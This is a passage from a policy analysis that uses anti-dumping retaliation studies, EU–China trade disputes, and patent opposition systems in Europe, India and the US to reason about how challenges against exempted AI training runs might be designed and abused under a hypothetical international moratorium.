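US officials have more reason to fear a formal complaint at the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), because a country that wins such a dispute may be allowed to raise tariffs on any American goods. The study therefore measured the threat to officials by the share of all US exports that went to a country, counted only if that country had brought a complaint against the United States before. It then used a two-stage model to estimate the chance that petitioners would name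 a country and the chance that a case against it would end in a duty or a settlement.

Both threats seem to work. When a country with an anti-dumping law bought 19 per cent of the industry's exports rather than 7 per cent, petitioners were 20 to 28 per cent less likely to name it. The reduction was only 11 per cent when Blonigen and Bown counted exports of the disputed product alone, which suggests that firms also worry about retaliation against their other products. US officials were 8 to 10 per cent less likely to rule against a country with a record of complaints if it bought 14 per cent of US exports rather than 5 per cent. The effect on officials was clear only from 1990, when governments began to use the formal dispute process against anti-dumping duties.

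The model includes each combined measure without its separate parts, which is a weakness because petitioners might spare a big customer for reasons unrelated to its anti-dumping law, such as owning factories there. The paper's averages are somewhat reassuring. Among countries with a law, the industries had sent an average of 10.9 per cent of their exports to each country they named and 15.7 per cent to each one they spared. For countries without a law, the published averages imply about 2 per cent, whether the country was named or spared. Export ties therefore seem to have protected mainly the countries that could retaliate, although few of the others bought enough to test this properly.

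The study also covers only petitions that firms had already decided to file. It shows that fear of retaliation changes which countries firms name, but not how often it stops them from filing at all, so it may understate the total effect. This makes the study less informative about a moratorium, because a steelmaker that is afraid of Canada can leave Canada out and still file against Brazil, whereas Norland has only one rival worth delaying.

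### How the practice spread

Blonigen and Bown cite work by Thomas Prusa and Susan Skeath that found a tit-for-tat pattern in anti-dumping cases worldwide between 1980 and 1998. Until the mid-1980s, Australia, Canada, the European Community, New Zealand and the United States brought almost every case. From 1993, other countries brought more than half of each year's cases. Many of these countries had long been targets themselves. South Korea had faced nearly 40 investigations before it opened its first in 1985, and Brazil had faced 55 before it opened its first in 1988.

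About half of all cases against market economies in those years targeted a country that had previously filed a case against the complainant. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because the countries that file most are also among the largest exporters, so even a government with no grudge would often file against them. South Africa brought 15 cases in 1994, 11 of them against countries that had previously accused it. Those countries made up only 5 per cent of its suppliers, but that percentage counts a tiny supplier the same as the United States.

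Feinberg and Reynolds (2006), in *The Spread of Antidumping Regimes and the Role of Retaliation in Filings*, took account of this problem. They used WTO records for 1995 to 2003, when 41 members opened cases, and controlled for the amount of trade between each pair of countries and for economic, industrial and political differences. They still found strong evidence that retaliation was a significant motive. By then, American exporters had faced 139 anti-dumping cases in 20 countries.

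Retaliation also seems to lead governments to pass anti-dumping laws. *What Explains the Proliferation of Antidumping Laws?* (Vandenbussche and Zanardi, 2007) tracks 108 countries that had no such law in 1980, 61 of which had adopted one by 2003. About 12 additional anti-dumping measures against a country's exporters raised its chance of adopting a law in a given year by 14.4 per cent. Once a country had a law, two more measures against it in the previous year raised by 22 per cent the chance that it would start using the law.

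These effects are moderate. Having joined the WTO within the past five years raised the chance of adoption by 82 per cent, far more than a dozen hostile measures did. Governments that had recently cut their tariffs were also more likely to adopt an anti-dumping law, probably because they wanted to be able to restore some protection later. By Vandenbussche and Zanardi's own figures, retaliation was one of several causes of the laws' spread, though they treat it as central.

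Anti-dumping cases can also cluster when no country is trying to retaliate. If an American duty diverts Korean steel to Mexico, Mexican mills may file against Korea too. *Antidumping Echoing* (2016) found that countries' anti-dumping actions depend on one another, and diverted trade could be one reason. But diverted trade would not explain why a country files against one that had already filed against it.

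### A threat loses its force when a rival carries it out

These findings are compatible because they cover different times. The heavy users of the early 1980s could accuse most countries without fear of retaliation, since few of their targets had an anti-dumping law. The targets then adopted such laws, and some used them. By the 1990s, an American firm with large exports to one of these countries had a reason to leave it out of a petition, while the governments on both sides still had old cases to respond to.

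A threat to retaliate also deters only if the state making it would otherwise hold back. Norland has a reason not to challenge Estria's training runs if Estria will challenge Norland's only in response. But if Estria already challenges every Norland run, Norland has nothing more to lose by filing. Each act of retaliation that becomes routine therefore weakens deterrence, because a state will face it whether or not it files.

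In *Friendly Fire?*, Feinberg and Reynolds describe how a government might adopt an anti-dumping policy to deter other users but end up in a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each side does better by filing cases whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither filed.

Blonigen and Bown were more hopeful. They thought the spread of anti-dumping laws might eventually produce something like a cold war, in which every country could bring cases but few would. That had not happened by the time they wrote. Governments opened an average of 144 investigations a year from 1980 to 1985 and 318 a year in 2000 and 2001, according to figures cited in *The pattern of US antidumping* (Bown, Hoekman and Ozden, 2003). Fear of retaliation may have slowed this growth, but it clearly had not stopped it.

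### Electric cars, brandy, pork and cheese

The European Union and China appear to have recently retaliated against each other's exports. In October 2023 the European Commission opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars, without a complaint from European carmakers. A subsidy case resembles an anti-dumping case and can end in the same kind of extra duty. The Commission argued that state support, including cheap finance and batteries, allowed Chinese producers to undercut European producers and threatened to injure the European industry.

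Over the next eleven months, China's commerce ministry opened three cases against European food and drink.

| Product | Opened | Final duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese electric cars | 4 October 2023 | 7.8 to 35.3%, on top of the usual 10% | October 2024 |
| European brandy | 5 January 2024 | 27.7 to 34.9% | July 2025 |
| European pork | 17 June 2024 | 4.9 to 19.8% | December 2025 |
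| European dairy products | 21 August 2024 | 7.4 to 11.7% | February 2026 |

China opened the pork case five days after the Commission announced provisional duties on cars, and the dairy case one day after the Commission set out the final rates it planned. China's ministry said that it was acting on applications from Chinese producers, who complained of dumped brandy and pork and of European farm subsidies. The producers may have had a real complaint, and the government may still have chosen to act on it when doing so was most useful in the dispute over cars.

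The threat seems to have influenced some European governments, but the car duties still went ahead. Spain, a major pork exporter, supported the provisional duties in an advisory vote in July 2024 but abstained on the final ones that October. China later softened its own measures, exempting brandy producers that agreed to minimum prices and setting final duties on pork and dairy well below the provisional ones, which had reached 62.4 per cent for pork and 42.7 per cent for dairy.

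China's retaliation also hurt cognac makers and pig farmers, who had not asked for an investigation of electric cars. A private petitioner can largely ignore such losses because other industries bear them. A government that files a challenge will face complaints from every industry that is hurt, so retaliation should restrain a state more than a private petitioner such as a steel company.

### A complaint against the opening of a case

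On 23 September 2024, the EU complained to the WTO about China's decision to open an investigation into EU dairy products. The investigation was about a month old, and China had not yet imposed a duty. The EU had never before contested an investigation at that stage. An open investigation can itself reduce an exporter's sales, so winning a complaint later would undo only part of the damage.

WTO rules require much the same evidence for a subsidy application as for an anti-dumping petition. The EU argued that the Chinese dairy producers' application did not meet this standard, so the ministry should not have opened the case. Because the claim concerned the evidence the ministry had at the time, a panel could uphold it even if investigators later found subsidies.

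The EU's dairy complaint, DS628, began with consultations, which must take place before any ruling. If these talks do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel of adjudicators. The WTO set up a panel on the EU's separate brandy complaint in April 2025, but the dairy complaint had not reached that stage. China completed the dairy investigation in February 2026 without any WTO ruling on whether it should have begun.

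A similar right to contest the opening of a challenge would help in a moratorium only if rulings came much faster. If Norland's challenge stops Estria's training run for three months, Estria needs a ruling on Norland's evidence within days. A ruling a year later could only discourage weak challenges in future.

### Countries that cannot answer

American petitioners were much more likely to name some countries than others. Bown and colleagues used the same list of 2,015 possible targets to calculate how often petitioners named a country when they could have.

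| Possible target, 1980 to 1998 | How often petitioners named it |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 26% |
| Richer developing countries | 33% |
| Poorer developing countries | 42% |
| China | 66% |

China had no anti-dumping law until 1997 and was outside the WTO for the whole period, so American firms and officials had little to fear from either kind of retaliation for most of that time. Poorer WTO members were also in a weak position because they bought too few American goods for their tariffs to hurt.

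Bown and colleagues attribute only part of the difference to weakness. Developing countries often export goods such as clothing, which compete with well-organised American industries. High tariffs at home can also keep an exporter's domestic prices up, which makes its export prices look unfairly low. And a poor country may lack the lawyers and officials to defend itself. Developing countries were the targets in almost two-thirds of successful US cases but brought only a third of the international disputes over US anti-dumping measures.

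*What Triggers an Anti-Dumping Petition?* (Hillberry and McCalman, 2009), a preliminary study of petitions from 1998 to 2004, used monthly trade data to account for how much each country sold and how fast its sales were growing. Poor countries, and China in particular, were still more likely to be named in a petition. China had its own anti-dumping law throughout those years, so acquiring the means to retaliate did not quickly change how American firms treated it.

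The ability to retaliate does not always protect even a strong country. In the 1990s the United States could do more damage in return than almost any other country, yet only China faced more anti-dumping investigations. American firms had filed so many cases that many countries had a reason to retaliate.

### What has to be true for reciprocity to restrain

In the filing condition, reciprocity is the product rL, where r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would cause the filer. The trade cases help break down both terms. The loss depends on how much the filer has exposed to retaliation. The chance of retaliation is the product of three probabilities: that the two states will deal with each other again, that the target knows who filed, and that its response results in a stay.

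Suppose Norland and Estria have five exempted training runs each. Leaving retaliation aside, each challenge is worth 29.25 to Norland, and a state loses 60 when one of its runs is stayed for three months. Norland would gain about 146 by challenging all five of Estria's runs, but it would lose 300 if Estria retaliated successfully against all five of its own. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the two states will meet again, and Estria's retaliation is certain to succeed if they do, Norland's expected loss from retaliation is 270. This is more than it would gain, so it does not file. Changing any one of these assumptions can reverse the decision.

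| Situation | Norland's gain | Expected loss from the answer | Does Norland file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs each | 146 | 270 | no |
| Only a 40% chance of meeting again | 146 | 120 | yes |
| Estria has a 50% chance of identifying the filer | 146 | 135 | yes |
| Reviewers let through 40% of Estria's answers | 146 | 108 | yes |
| Ten runs for Estria, two for Norland | 293 | 108 | yes |

Repeated dealings matter because retaliation comes after the act it punishes. Two firms that expect to sell in each other's markets for decades can reach an unspoken truce, as in the model behind Blonigen and Bown's study. States have much less reason to keep such a truce if they expect the moratorium to collapse next year.

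To retaliate, Estria also has to know who brought the challenge. A trade petition identifies the industry behind it, and it was clear who had opened the case on Chinese cars. Under a moratorium, Norland could conceal its role by having a friendly government file the challenge, or by relying on a rule that kept the filer's name secret. Drafters might still want such a rule to protect a small state like Sudmark from retaliation.

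The requirement that retaliatory accusations have merit is the most awkward condition for drafters. If Estria may make only well-founded accusations, and Norland has followed the rules in its own training runs, Estria cannot retaliate. A strict evidentiary threshold does not harm reciprocity if it also blocks Norland's initial challenge. But if Norland has just enough evidence to meet the threshold and Estria has none, Norland could delay its rival without risking a challenge in return. Reciprocity works best when Estria can retaliate even against a run that followed the rules, which means that the treaty would rely on the threat of further abusive challenges to deter the first one.

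### Two AI powers with unequal numbers of runs

The last row of the table may be the most realistic, since two AI powers are unlikely to need the same number of exemptions at the same time. With the other values unchanged, Norland does not file as long as Estria has fewer than about 1.85 times as many runs. When Estria has ten runs and Norland has two, Norland files. Estria does not file first, because it would gain about 59 and expect to lose 540. When the gap is this large, the threat of retaliation deters only the state with more runs.

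The value of the runs matters as well as their number. If each of Norland's two runs were worth five times as much to it as an ordinary run, its expected loss would be 540 and it would not challenge Estria's ten. A state that asks for only a few exemptions might well save them for projects it values highly.

Estria could also retaliate outside the treaty, as China appears to have answered duties on cars with duties on brandy. At ten runs to two, it would need to add an expected loss of about 185 to deter Norland, and tariffs or export controls might impose that loss. But Estria could also use these measures against Sudmark, which has no training runs to challenge and so need not fear retaliation inside the treaty.

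Drafters could reduce the imbalance by limiting each state to as many challenges as it has exempted runs under way. Norland could then challenge only two of Estria's ten runs. It would gain about 59 and expect to lose 108 if Estria challenged both of Norland's runs, so it would hold back. However, the rule would leave Sudmark with no challenges. A workable version would have to give some to states without runs, and Norland would then have an obvious reason to seek alliances with them.

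## Patent oppositions in Europe and India

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for up to twenty years. Patent offices sometimes grant patents they should have refused, so many countries let outsiders object in a proceeding called a patent opposition. At the European Patent Office (EPO), opponents file after the office grants the patent, and the patent stays in force while examiners reconsider it. In India, anyone can also oppose an application before grant, and the applicant must wait for its patent until the office decides the opposition.

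Opponents in both systems have concealed their identities by having others file for them, and neither system has done much to punish bad faith. Yet Indian courts have complained for years about opponents who file one objection after another to delay a patent, a tactic that would achieve little in Europe.

| | EPO | India, before grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | anyone except the patent's owner | anyone |
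| When | within nine months of grant | from publication of the application until the office decides |
| Fee | under €1,000 | none until March 2024, now Rs 4,000 or Rs 20,000 |
| The patent in the meantime | in force | not yet granted |
| Time to a decision | 19 months on average in simple cases | no overall limit |

### An opposition that stops nothing

An opponent at the EPO does not have to show that the patent harms it. It pays the fee and sets out its objections, for example that the invention was not new. Three examiners hear all the oppositions to the same patent together. Their chair cannot be the person who chaired the panel that granted the patent. The examiners can revoke the patent, narrow it or leave it as it is.

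Opponents contested 2.1 per cent of granted patents in 2025, according to the EPO's 2025 quality report. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for digital technology to 8.5 per cent for food and farming. Carlick (2018) reported in *Testing the waters* that the overall rate was 3.7 per cent in 2017. Valuable medicines attract the most opponents. Patents on Novartis's heart drug Entresto and Boehringer Ingelheim's diabetes drug Jardiance top the list in Mewburn Ellis's *Most opposed patents of 2025*.

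Most oppositions at the EPO get the patent revoked or narrowed. In 2023 the EPO revoked 38 per cent of opposed patents, narrowed about 32 per cent and upheld 30 per cent, according to Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office*. These proportions were consistent from 2018 to 2025, apart from the pandemic year of 2020, according to the EPO's report.

A standard case took 19.1 months on average in 2025. That average excludes cases with more than one opponent, so the most contested patents probably take longer. Parties appeal about 42 per cent of decisions, and the EPO's boards of appeal decided most of their cases in under two years, according to Reddie & Grose's *EPO Board of Appeal Activity* (2026).

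Patent owners do badly on appeal. According to Bardehle's *UPC Fact Check* (2025), the boards decided 696 opposition appeals on their substance in 2024, revoking 60 per cent of the patents, narrowing 35 per cent and upholding 5 per cent as granted. Mewburn Ellis points out that the 5 per cent understates owners' success, because the boards count dismissed appeals separately and some of those concern patents that had already survived opposition intact.

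An opposition that goes to appeal can therefore last more than three years, and the owner can enforce the patent throughout because the opposition does not stay enforcement. If the boards then revoke the patent, competitors have spent those years avoiding an invention that nobody should have owned, and customers may have paid too much for it.

An opponent who expects to lose gains much less from the delay. The case may worry the owner's investors, and a national court will sometimes pause an infringement suit until the EPO has ruled, but filing usually does not let the opponent start selling its own product. The value of delay in the filing condition is therefore close to zero, so opponents should file mainly when they think they can win. The high success rate fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the patents worth opposing are those whose owners claimed too much.

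### Each side pays its own costs

Under Article 104 of the European Patent Convention, each party pays its own costs unless fairness requires a different split. Examiners seldom order a different split, and losing the case is not enough to justify one. They order one mainly when a party has wasted the other's money, for instance by producing an important document late without a good reason or by missing a hearing it had asked for.

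This keeps opposition affordable for a small company or a charity, which knows it will normally pay only for its own lawyers. It also lets a rich competitor force a patent owner to spend money on a defence and never recover it. But the competitor must also pay for its own case, so this is a poor way to hurt a rival of equal size.

### Opponents who file for someone else

A company may want to oppose a patent without revealing that it plans a competing product, or without upsetting an owner whose licences it needs. It can pay a front person, often called a straw man, to file the opposition in its place. The EPO's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, allowed this in two January 1999 rulings, *G 3/97 (Opposition on behalf of a third party)* and *G 4/97*, which concerned a patent owned by Genentech.

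The tribunal held that the named opponent may act for somebody else, unless the arrangement gets around the law by an abuse of process, which makes the opposition inadmissible. Such abuses include secretly acting for the patent's owner and doing a patent attorney's work on another's behalf without the qualifications. Whoever alleges abuse must prove it with "clear and convincing evidence", according to the EPO's official text (1999). The convention lets anyone oppose a patent, whatever their interest in the result, so there was little reason to ask whose interest lay behind the filing.

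Patent owners have tried to reopen the question. In a case described in K's Law's *T 1895/06* (2010), an owner complained that its opponent knew whom it was fighting while the owner did not, and asked whether that was compatible with human rights law. It also asked whether an opposition was admissible if the use of a front person delayed the procedure. In a later case, T 1839/18, a board saw no reason to depart from the 1999 rulings (Just Patent Law, 2021). One argument in that decision is that every opponent does the public a service, because revocation removes an undeserved monopoly, amendment narrows one that is too broad, and even a failed opposition makes the law more certain.

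It is hard to prove that a company has used a straw man to circumvent the rules. *T 0384/15 Circumvention via straw man must always be proven* (2018) describes an appeal by Santarelli, whose opposition the EPO had rejected. Bose GmbH sought to join the case during the appeal. The patent owner said that Santarelli had been acting for Bose all along, but Bose denied it and the board allowed Bose to join.

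A hidden filer escapes retaliation, and any fine or filing ban falls on the front person, whom the filer can replace. If Norland could file this way, its expected costs would fall from 25.75 to 1, and its margin would rise from 9.25 to 34.

Sudmark would also gain from filing anonymously. Its costs would fall from 24.75 to 1, raising its margin from 0.25 to 24, so it could challenge a run on weaker evidence. Anonymity therefore encourages both honest and dishonest challengers. Without a stay, Norland might still file on its slim chance of winning, but Estria's run would continue, so the filing would do Estria little harm.

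A treaty could require each challenger to tell the reviewers, but not the target, who is behind its filing. The reviewers could then punish abuse and count repeat filings, while Estria would not know that Sudmark was behind the challenge. The United States goes further by requiring petitioners in its patent reviews to name the parties behind them. Either rule fails if the filer lies, and the Bose case suggests that a target will struggle to prove the lie.

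### A patent that waits

India's Patents Act lists eleven grounds for opposing an application before grant, including that the invention is obvious or that the applicant has not described it clearly. Until 2005, only people with an interest in the matter could file an opposition. Parliament then let anyone file, so that researchers and non-governmental organisations could bring information to the Controller, the official who decides on the application. Justice Nitin Jamdar of the Bombay High Court set out this history in *Dhaval Diyora vs Union Of India And Ors* (2020).

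The Controller cannot grant a patent until six months after the application is published. Opponents can file until the Controller decides on the application, and the Controller must decide any pending opposition at the same time. Grant typically takes three to five years, according to Chambers' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026), and several oppositions can delay it further.

An applicant cannot sue anyone for infringement during this time, and the patent's twenty-year term is already running. Law.asia reports that makers of generic medicines often launch their own versions during the wait, and that Indian law does not extend a patent to compensate for the office's delays. Launching early is risky because a successful applicant can later claim damages going back to publication, but a generic maker may still do it if it doubts that the patent will survive.

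India also allows opposition after grant, and as in Europe, the patent stays in force while the opposition is pending. Only an interested person can file one, within a year of the publication of the grant. An opponent who loses before grant cannot appeal but can file a post-grant opposition or seek revocation of the patent, according to *Challenges to patents*, part of the World Intellectual Property Organization's guide for judges.

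### Ten oppositions to one application

Novartis filed an international patent application in November 2006, and the Indian patent office published it in August 2007. The first opposition arrived on 26 May 2016, the day before a hearing on the office's own examination. Nine more had arrived by November 2022. Three of the ten came from drug makers or their trade association, and seven came from individuals.

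A chronology in *Novartis Ag vs Natco Pharma Limited & Anr* (2024), a Delhi High Court judgment by Justice Yashwant Varma, shows how one filing could delay all the others. The patent office had scheduled hearings on the first four oppositions for March 2020. A fifth arrived three weeks beforehand, and the office postponed the hearings, then scheduled new ones for October. A sixth arrived the day after the office gave notice of the new hearings, and the generic drug maker Natco, one of the earlier opponents, obtained another postponement.

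In February 2021 an appeals tribunal ordered the office to decide all the oppositions within three months, but the office took until December 2022 to grant the patent. The tenth opponent had filed on 4 November 2022, one day after the hearings ended, and gave no reason for the delay.

By then, sixteen of the patent's twenty years had passed. The oppositions cannot account for all sixteen, since more than nine years passed before anyone filed one, and the office did not issue its first examination report until 2015. An earlier judgment in the dispute had blamed both sides, because Novartis kept amending its application and new opponents kept appearing. The judge also described how, with no deadline for filing oppositions, a slow decision on one leaves time for another, which slows the decision further.

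Varma and his colleague declined to assign blame, but they wrote that opponents must not abuse their right to file at any time before grant to delay a patent. The two judges also removed one cause of delay by holding that opponents have a right to a hearing on their own objections and on changes the applicant volunteers, but not on the Controller's examination. Natco had argued that the Controller should hear opponents before ordering any change to an application, and a single judge had agreed. Natco petitioned the Supreme Court, which listed *Natco Pharma Limited Vs Novartis AG and another* (2024) for 11 March 2024.

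The ruling did not shorten the filing period. An earlier Delhi judgment, issued in 2010 in a case brought by Snehlata Gupte, had also tried to deal with the problem. According to WIPO's guide, it stopped serial oppositions, but the first of the ten oppositions to Novartis's application was filed six years later.

Indian courts have been more successful at rejecting oppositions filed after the decision. *Life Sciences and Pharma IP 2026* (Anand, Mittal and Narula, 2026) describes a case in which an opponent filed against Vertex Pharmaceuticals on 28 November 2023, the day the Controller signed the grant. The court rejected the opposition because the patent had already been granted. This prevents opponents from reopening a decided case, but it doesn't stop them from filing a week before the decision.

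### The diamond merchant and the Rs 25,000 bill

Dhaval Diyora opposed a Pfizer patent application that the Indian patent office had refused in 2011 and again in 2015. On 10 August 2020 the appeals tribunal finished hearing Pfizer's appeal and announced that the company had won. Diyora filed the opposition eight days later. The tribunal rejected it as too late, because it had already decided the appeal and only had to give its reasons, and ordered the patent to be granted on 21 August. Diyora then asked the Bombay High Court to intervene.

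The court agreed that he could not file, because the right to oppose ends when the Controller decides. Otherwise someone could file a new opposition each time an applicant won an appeal, and the case might never finish.

The judges also asked how a businessman in the diamond trade had written a detailed critique of a pharmaceutical compound. His lawyers replied that he employed a team of researchers, but did not identify them or say who paid them. He had filed many other oppositions. The judges concluded that he was a "habitual frontman" for people who wanted only to delay patents, and ordered him to pay Pfizer Rs 25,000, or about $300.

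The judges meant the order as a warning, but the amount is tiny compared with what a delay can be worth. A generic maker earning Rs 10 million a month from a drug would make Rs 25,000 in less than two hours. The order also applied only to the front person. Nobody established who had sent him, so whoever stood to gain from the delay paid nothing and could hire someone else.

Managing IP's *Court curtails straw man patent oppositions in India* notes that a successful applicant never gets back the time it loses to a delay, even one of two years or less. To deter such delays, a court would have to identify the company behind the filing and charge it close to what it gained from the delay.

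### A fee and a first check

In March 2024 India changed its rules on pre-grant oppositions. Filing had been free. It now costs Rs 4,000 for an individual, a small business, a start-up or an educational institution, and Rs 20,000 for anyone else, according to Managing IP's *India embarks on new patent regime with aim of streamlining procedures*. Conventus Law converts these sums to about $50 and $250. Applicants now have two months to reply to an opposition instead of three.

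The fee for a pre-grant opposition does little to deter a company that profits from delay. A company that files through a front person pays only the individual rate, while a patients' society that does not qualify for the lower rate pays five times as much. The Gazette of India's *Patents Amendment Rules 2024* (2024) also sets the fee for a post-grant opposition at Rs 8,000 or Rs 40,000. This is twice the pre-grant fee, although a post-grant opposition does not delay the patent.

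The new first check could do more to limit delays from hopeless oppositions. Before asking the applicant to respond, the Controller must now decide whether an opposition makes out a prima facie case, meaning one that appears at first sight to deserve an answer. An opponent who fails this check can request a hearing, and the Controller must rule within a month of the hearing. A hopeless opposition should therefore delay the applicant by a few months at most.

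SpicyIP's *The New Patent Playbook in Action* (2025), a post on an Indian patent law blog, describes what may have been the first order under the new rule. Pharmazz, a drug company, had applied to patent an injectable form of the drug sovateltide. The opponent cited four earlier documents, and the Controller accepted that there was a prima facie case. One reader commented that the threshold is low because the Controller need only be satisfied that such a case exists.

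A low threshold filters out empty filings but not well-funded ones, because a company that can pay a front person can also pay a competent chemist. Diyora's opposition, for example, gave detailed scientific grounds and would probably have passed on its content.

SpicyIP found little firm data on how much oppositions slow India's patent office, and asked whether the number and training of examiners affected delays more. Indian and foreign applicants filed 110,375 patent applications in 2024–25, according to IIPLA's *India's intellectual property ecosystem*, so examiners have a large workload apart from oppositions.

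Very long waits have continued in individual cases. Legal60 reports that a court ordered a quick decision on Merck Sharp & Dohme's application for the cancer drug acalabrutinib. The company filed it in July 2012 and it drew four oppositions, but the office had still not decided it more than 14 years later. The case shows that the new rules did not clear the backlog, but it is little evidence of how they work for new applications, because this one was filed long before they took effect.

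### The patents that oppositions stopped

Patients' groups see the open procedure as a defence against weak drug patents, especially patents on small changes to existing medicines. Their best-known recent success concerned bedaquiline, a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Johnson & Johnson's main Indian patent on the drug was due to expire in July 2023, but the company had applied for another, on a salt form, that would have lasted until 2027. Tuberculosis survivors Nandita Venkatesan and Phumeza Tisile were among those who opposed the application. The Indian office refused it in March 2023, which cleared the way for generic versions.

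According to The Hindu (2023), in May 2006 the legal charity Lawyers Collective opposed a patent on a children's form of the HIV drug nevirapine on behalf of patients' groups, and India's patent office refused the patent in 2008. Indian law does not allow a patent on a new form of a known substance unless it works significantly better. The newspaper also lists failed patent applications for the cancer drug Glivec and two HIV drug combinations, all opposed by patients' groups or other civil society organisations.

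Some useful opponents look much like front persons. In an Indian case listed by SpicyIP (2024), an individual filed an opposition in 2017 to UCB's application for crystal forms of the drug rotigotine. The opponent did not appear at the final hearing, but the patent office accepted the objections on several grounds and refused the patent. A rule that rejected every opponent without an obvious interest would have excluded those objections.

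The objection to the new filing fee is that it discourages work the patent office needs, because a patient who gets a weak patent refused wins no money and every buyer of the medicine shares the benefit. Sudmark is in a similar position. A fee of Rs 4,000 is unlikely to have stopped the bedaquiline opposition by itself. The fee matters more to a group that wants to oppose a dozen applications, particularly if it must pay the Rs 20,000 rate and prepare stronger evidence at the start.

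Campaigners for access to medicines also dispute who causes the delay. *Delay Enables Monopoly* blames inaction at the patent office, which it argues harms patients. In the *Letter to DPIIT* (2026), sent in March to the government department responsible for patents, the signatories complained that the office had issued no orders in numerous oppositions after the hearings ended, although the rules ordinarily require a decision within one month. The letter lists applications for the antiviral molnupiravir and the cystic fibrosis drug lumacaftor among those still pending. A generic maker that fears a later claim for damages may stay out of the market while an application is pending, so an honest opponent can want a quick decision as much as the applicant does.

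### The stay or the sanctions

Serial oppositions became a problem in India but not at the EPO. The more important difference between the two is that an Indian opponent can delay a patent merely by filing, and for years could prolong the delay by arranging another filing. Sanctions cannot explain the contrast, because they were weak in both places. The EPO rarely orders one party to pay the other's costs, and it lets opponents file through a front person. India charged nothing to file until 2024, and when the Bombay court wanted to send abusers a message, it ordered one of them to pay about $300.

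A comparison within India supports the same conclusion. According to SpicyIP, opponents filed fewer than 200 post-grant oppositions a year, compared with more than 60,000 granted patents, and the complaints about serial filing concern pre-grant oppositions. The comparison is imperfect because a post-grant opponent must have an interest in the case. The signatories of the letter also say that the patent office has often failed to appoint the boards that hear post-grant oppositions, which would deter honest opponents too.

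The European deadline also helps. Everyone who wants to oppose a patent must do so within nine months, and the examiners hear the oppositions together, so later opponents cannot restart the process. If a moratorium made Norland file its three challenges in the same short period rather than one after another, and the reviewers heard them together, the challenges would delay Estria's run by about three months instead of nine.

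Abolishing the stay would have a serious drawback. If the Indian office had granted the second patent on bedaquiline and then taken as long to revoke it as the EPO and its boards of appeal can, Johnson & Johnson could have kept generic versions off the market for most of the extra time it wanted. A wrongly exempted training run would be worse, because it would take only months and nobody could undo it.

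A moratorium could therefore limit automatic stays to early challenges. Challenges filed within a few weeks of an exemption's approval would suspend the training run, and the reviewers would decide them together by a fixed date. Later challenges would proceed without a stay unless the reviewers ordered one because of strong new evidence. Sudmark could still report what it discovered in the third month, but Norland could no longer stop Estria's chips by withholding an accusation until the day after the hearing.

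## US patent reviews and the OpenSky sanctions

The United States has more rules against weak and repeated patent challenges than Europe or India. In 2022 its patent office punished a challenger for bad faith but let the challenge continue because the evidence looked strong, and the patent's owner lost. Since 2025 the office has refused many challenges without deciding whether they are right, and the number of new ones has fallen by almost two-thirds.

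### What a petitioner has to get past

An inter partes review is a trial at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) over whether a granted patent should stand. Anyone except the patent's owner can petition for one. The petitioner can argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, and must rely on earlier patents and publications. Three judges from the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board normally decide within a year of the start of the review. They rule separately on each challenged claim, which is a numbered sentence defining part of what the patent covers. In the first nine months after a patent is granted, challengers must instead use post-grant review, a similar procedure that allows more kinds of objection.

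The patent stays in force during the review, as it does in Europe. Many petitioners, however, are companies that the owner has sued for infringement, and they gain time if the judge agrees to pause the lawsuit until the board rules.

The fee for a petition runs to tens of thousands of dollars, compared with under €1,000 at the European Patent Office, and lawyers and technical experts cost far more. The statute, quoted in Baker Botts' *Estoppel Considerations In Post-Grant Proceedings* (2026), bars the USPTO's Director from starting a review without "a reasonable likelihood that the petitioner would prevail" on at least one claim. A company that the patent owner has sued must file within a year of receiving the complaint. After the board's final decision, the petitioner cannot raise in court any ground that it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review.

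This last rule penalises defendants that lose the review. They can no longer use their best objections to the patent at a trial that may cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, so the penalty grows with what they have at stake. A petitioner that nobody has sued faces no trial, so the rule doesn't penalise it.

A petition must also name every real party in interest, meaning everyone the petitioner is acting for. The patent office can punish a party that uses a review improperly, for example to harass a patent owner or cause delay, including by making it pay the other side's legal fees.

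### A verdict and a copied petition

VLSI Technology, a company that makes its money from patents, sued Intel in 2019. Intel petitioned the board to review the patents, but the board refused because the lawsuit was already well advanced and raised many of the same issues. In early 2021, the jury awarded VLSI $675 million for one patent, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2022). It awarded another $1.5 billion for a second patent, according to Akin Gump's *USPTO Director Issues Second Sua Sponte Precedential Decision Addressing Abuse of Process*. The board had still not ruled on whether Intel's objections to either patent were right.

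A company called OpenSky Industries was formed about two months later, according to IP Update. VLSI had never sued it. OpenSky petitioned for a review of the $675 million patent, copying much of its petition from Intel's (Olwell, Muñoz and Hladik, 2022, *USPTO Director Issues Sua Sponte Precedential Decision Addressing Abuse of IPR Process*). This time the board agreed to hear the case. Intel had missed the one-year limit for filing its own petition, but the law lets a latecomer join a review that someone else has started, and Intel joined OpenSky's.

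According to USPTO's *Director Vidal issues a precedential Director review decision*, OpenSky then sought money from Intel, which wanted the case to succeed, and also offered to undermine the case if VLSI paid it.

VLSI and Intel both had a reason to pay OpenSky. If, for example, its petition had a one-in-four chance of wiping out the $675 million award, VLSI would have gained by paying anything up to about $170 million to have it dropped, and Intel by paying up to the same amount to keep it going. Unlike a nuisance suit, the petition was valuable because it might well succeed. A stricter evidentiary threshold would therefore not have kept it out, and stronger evidence would only have raised the price of dropping it.

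### Removing the filer and keeping the case

Kathi Vidal, then Director of the USPTO, ruled on 4 October 2022 that OpenSky had abused the patent review process. She had given it a chance to show a legitimate reason for filing, but it offered none that she could verify. She concluded that its only aim was to extort money from whoever would pay, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Patent Office Director Vidal Finds OpenSky’s IPR Conduct to be Abuse*.

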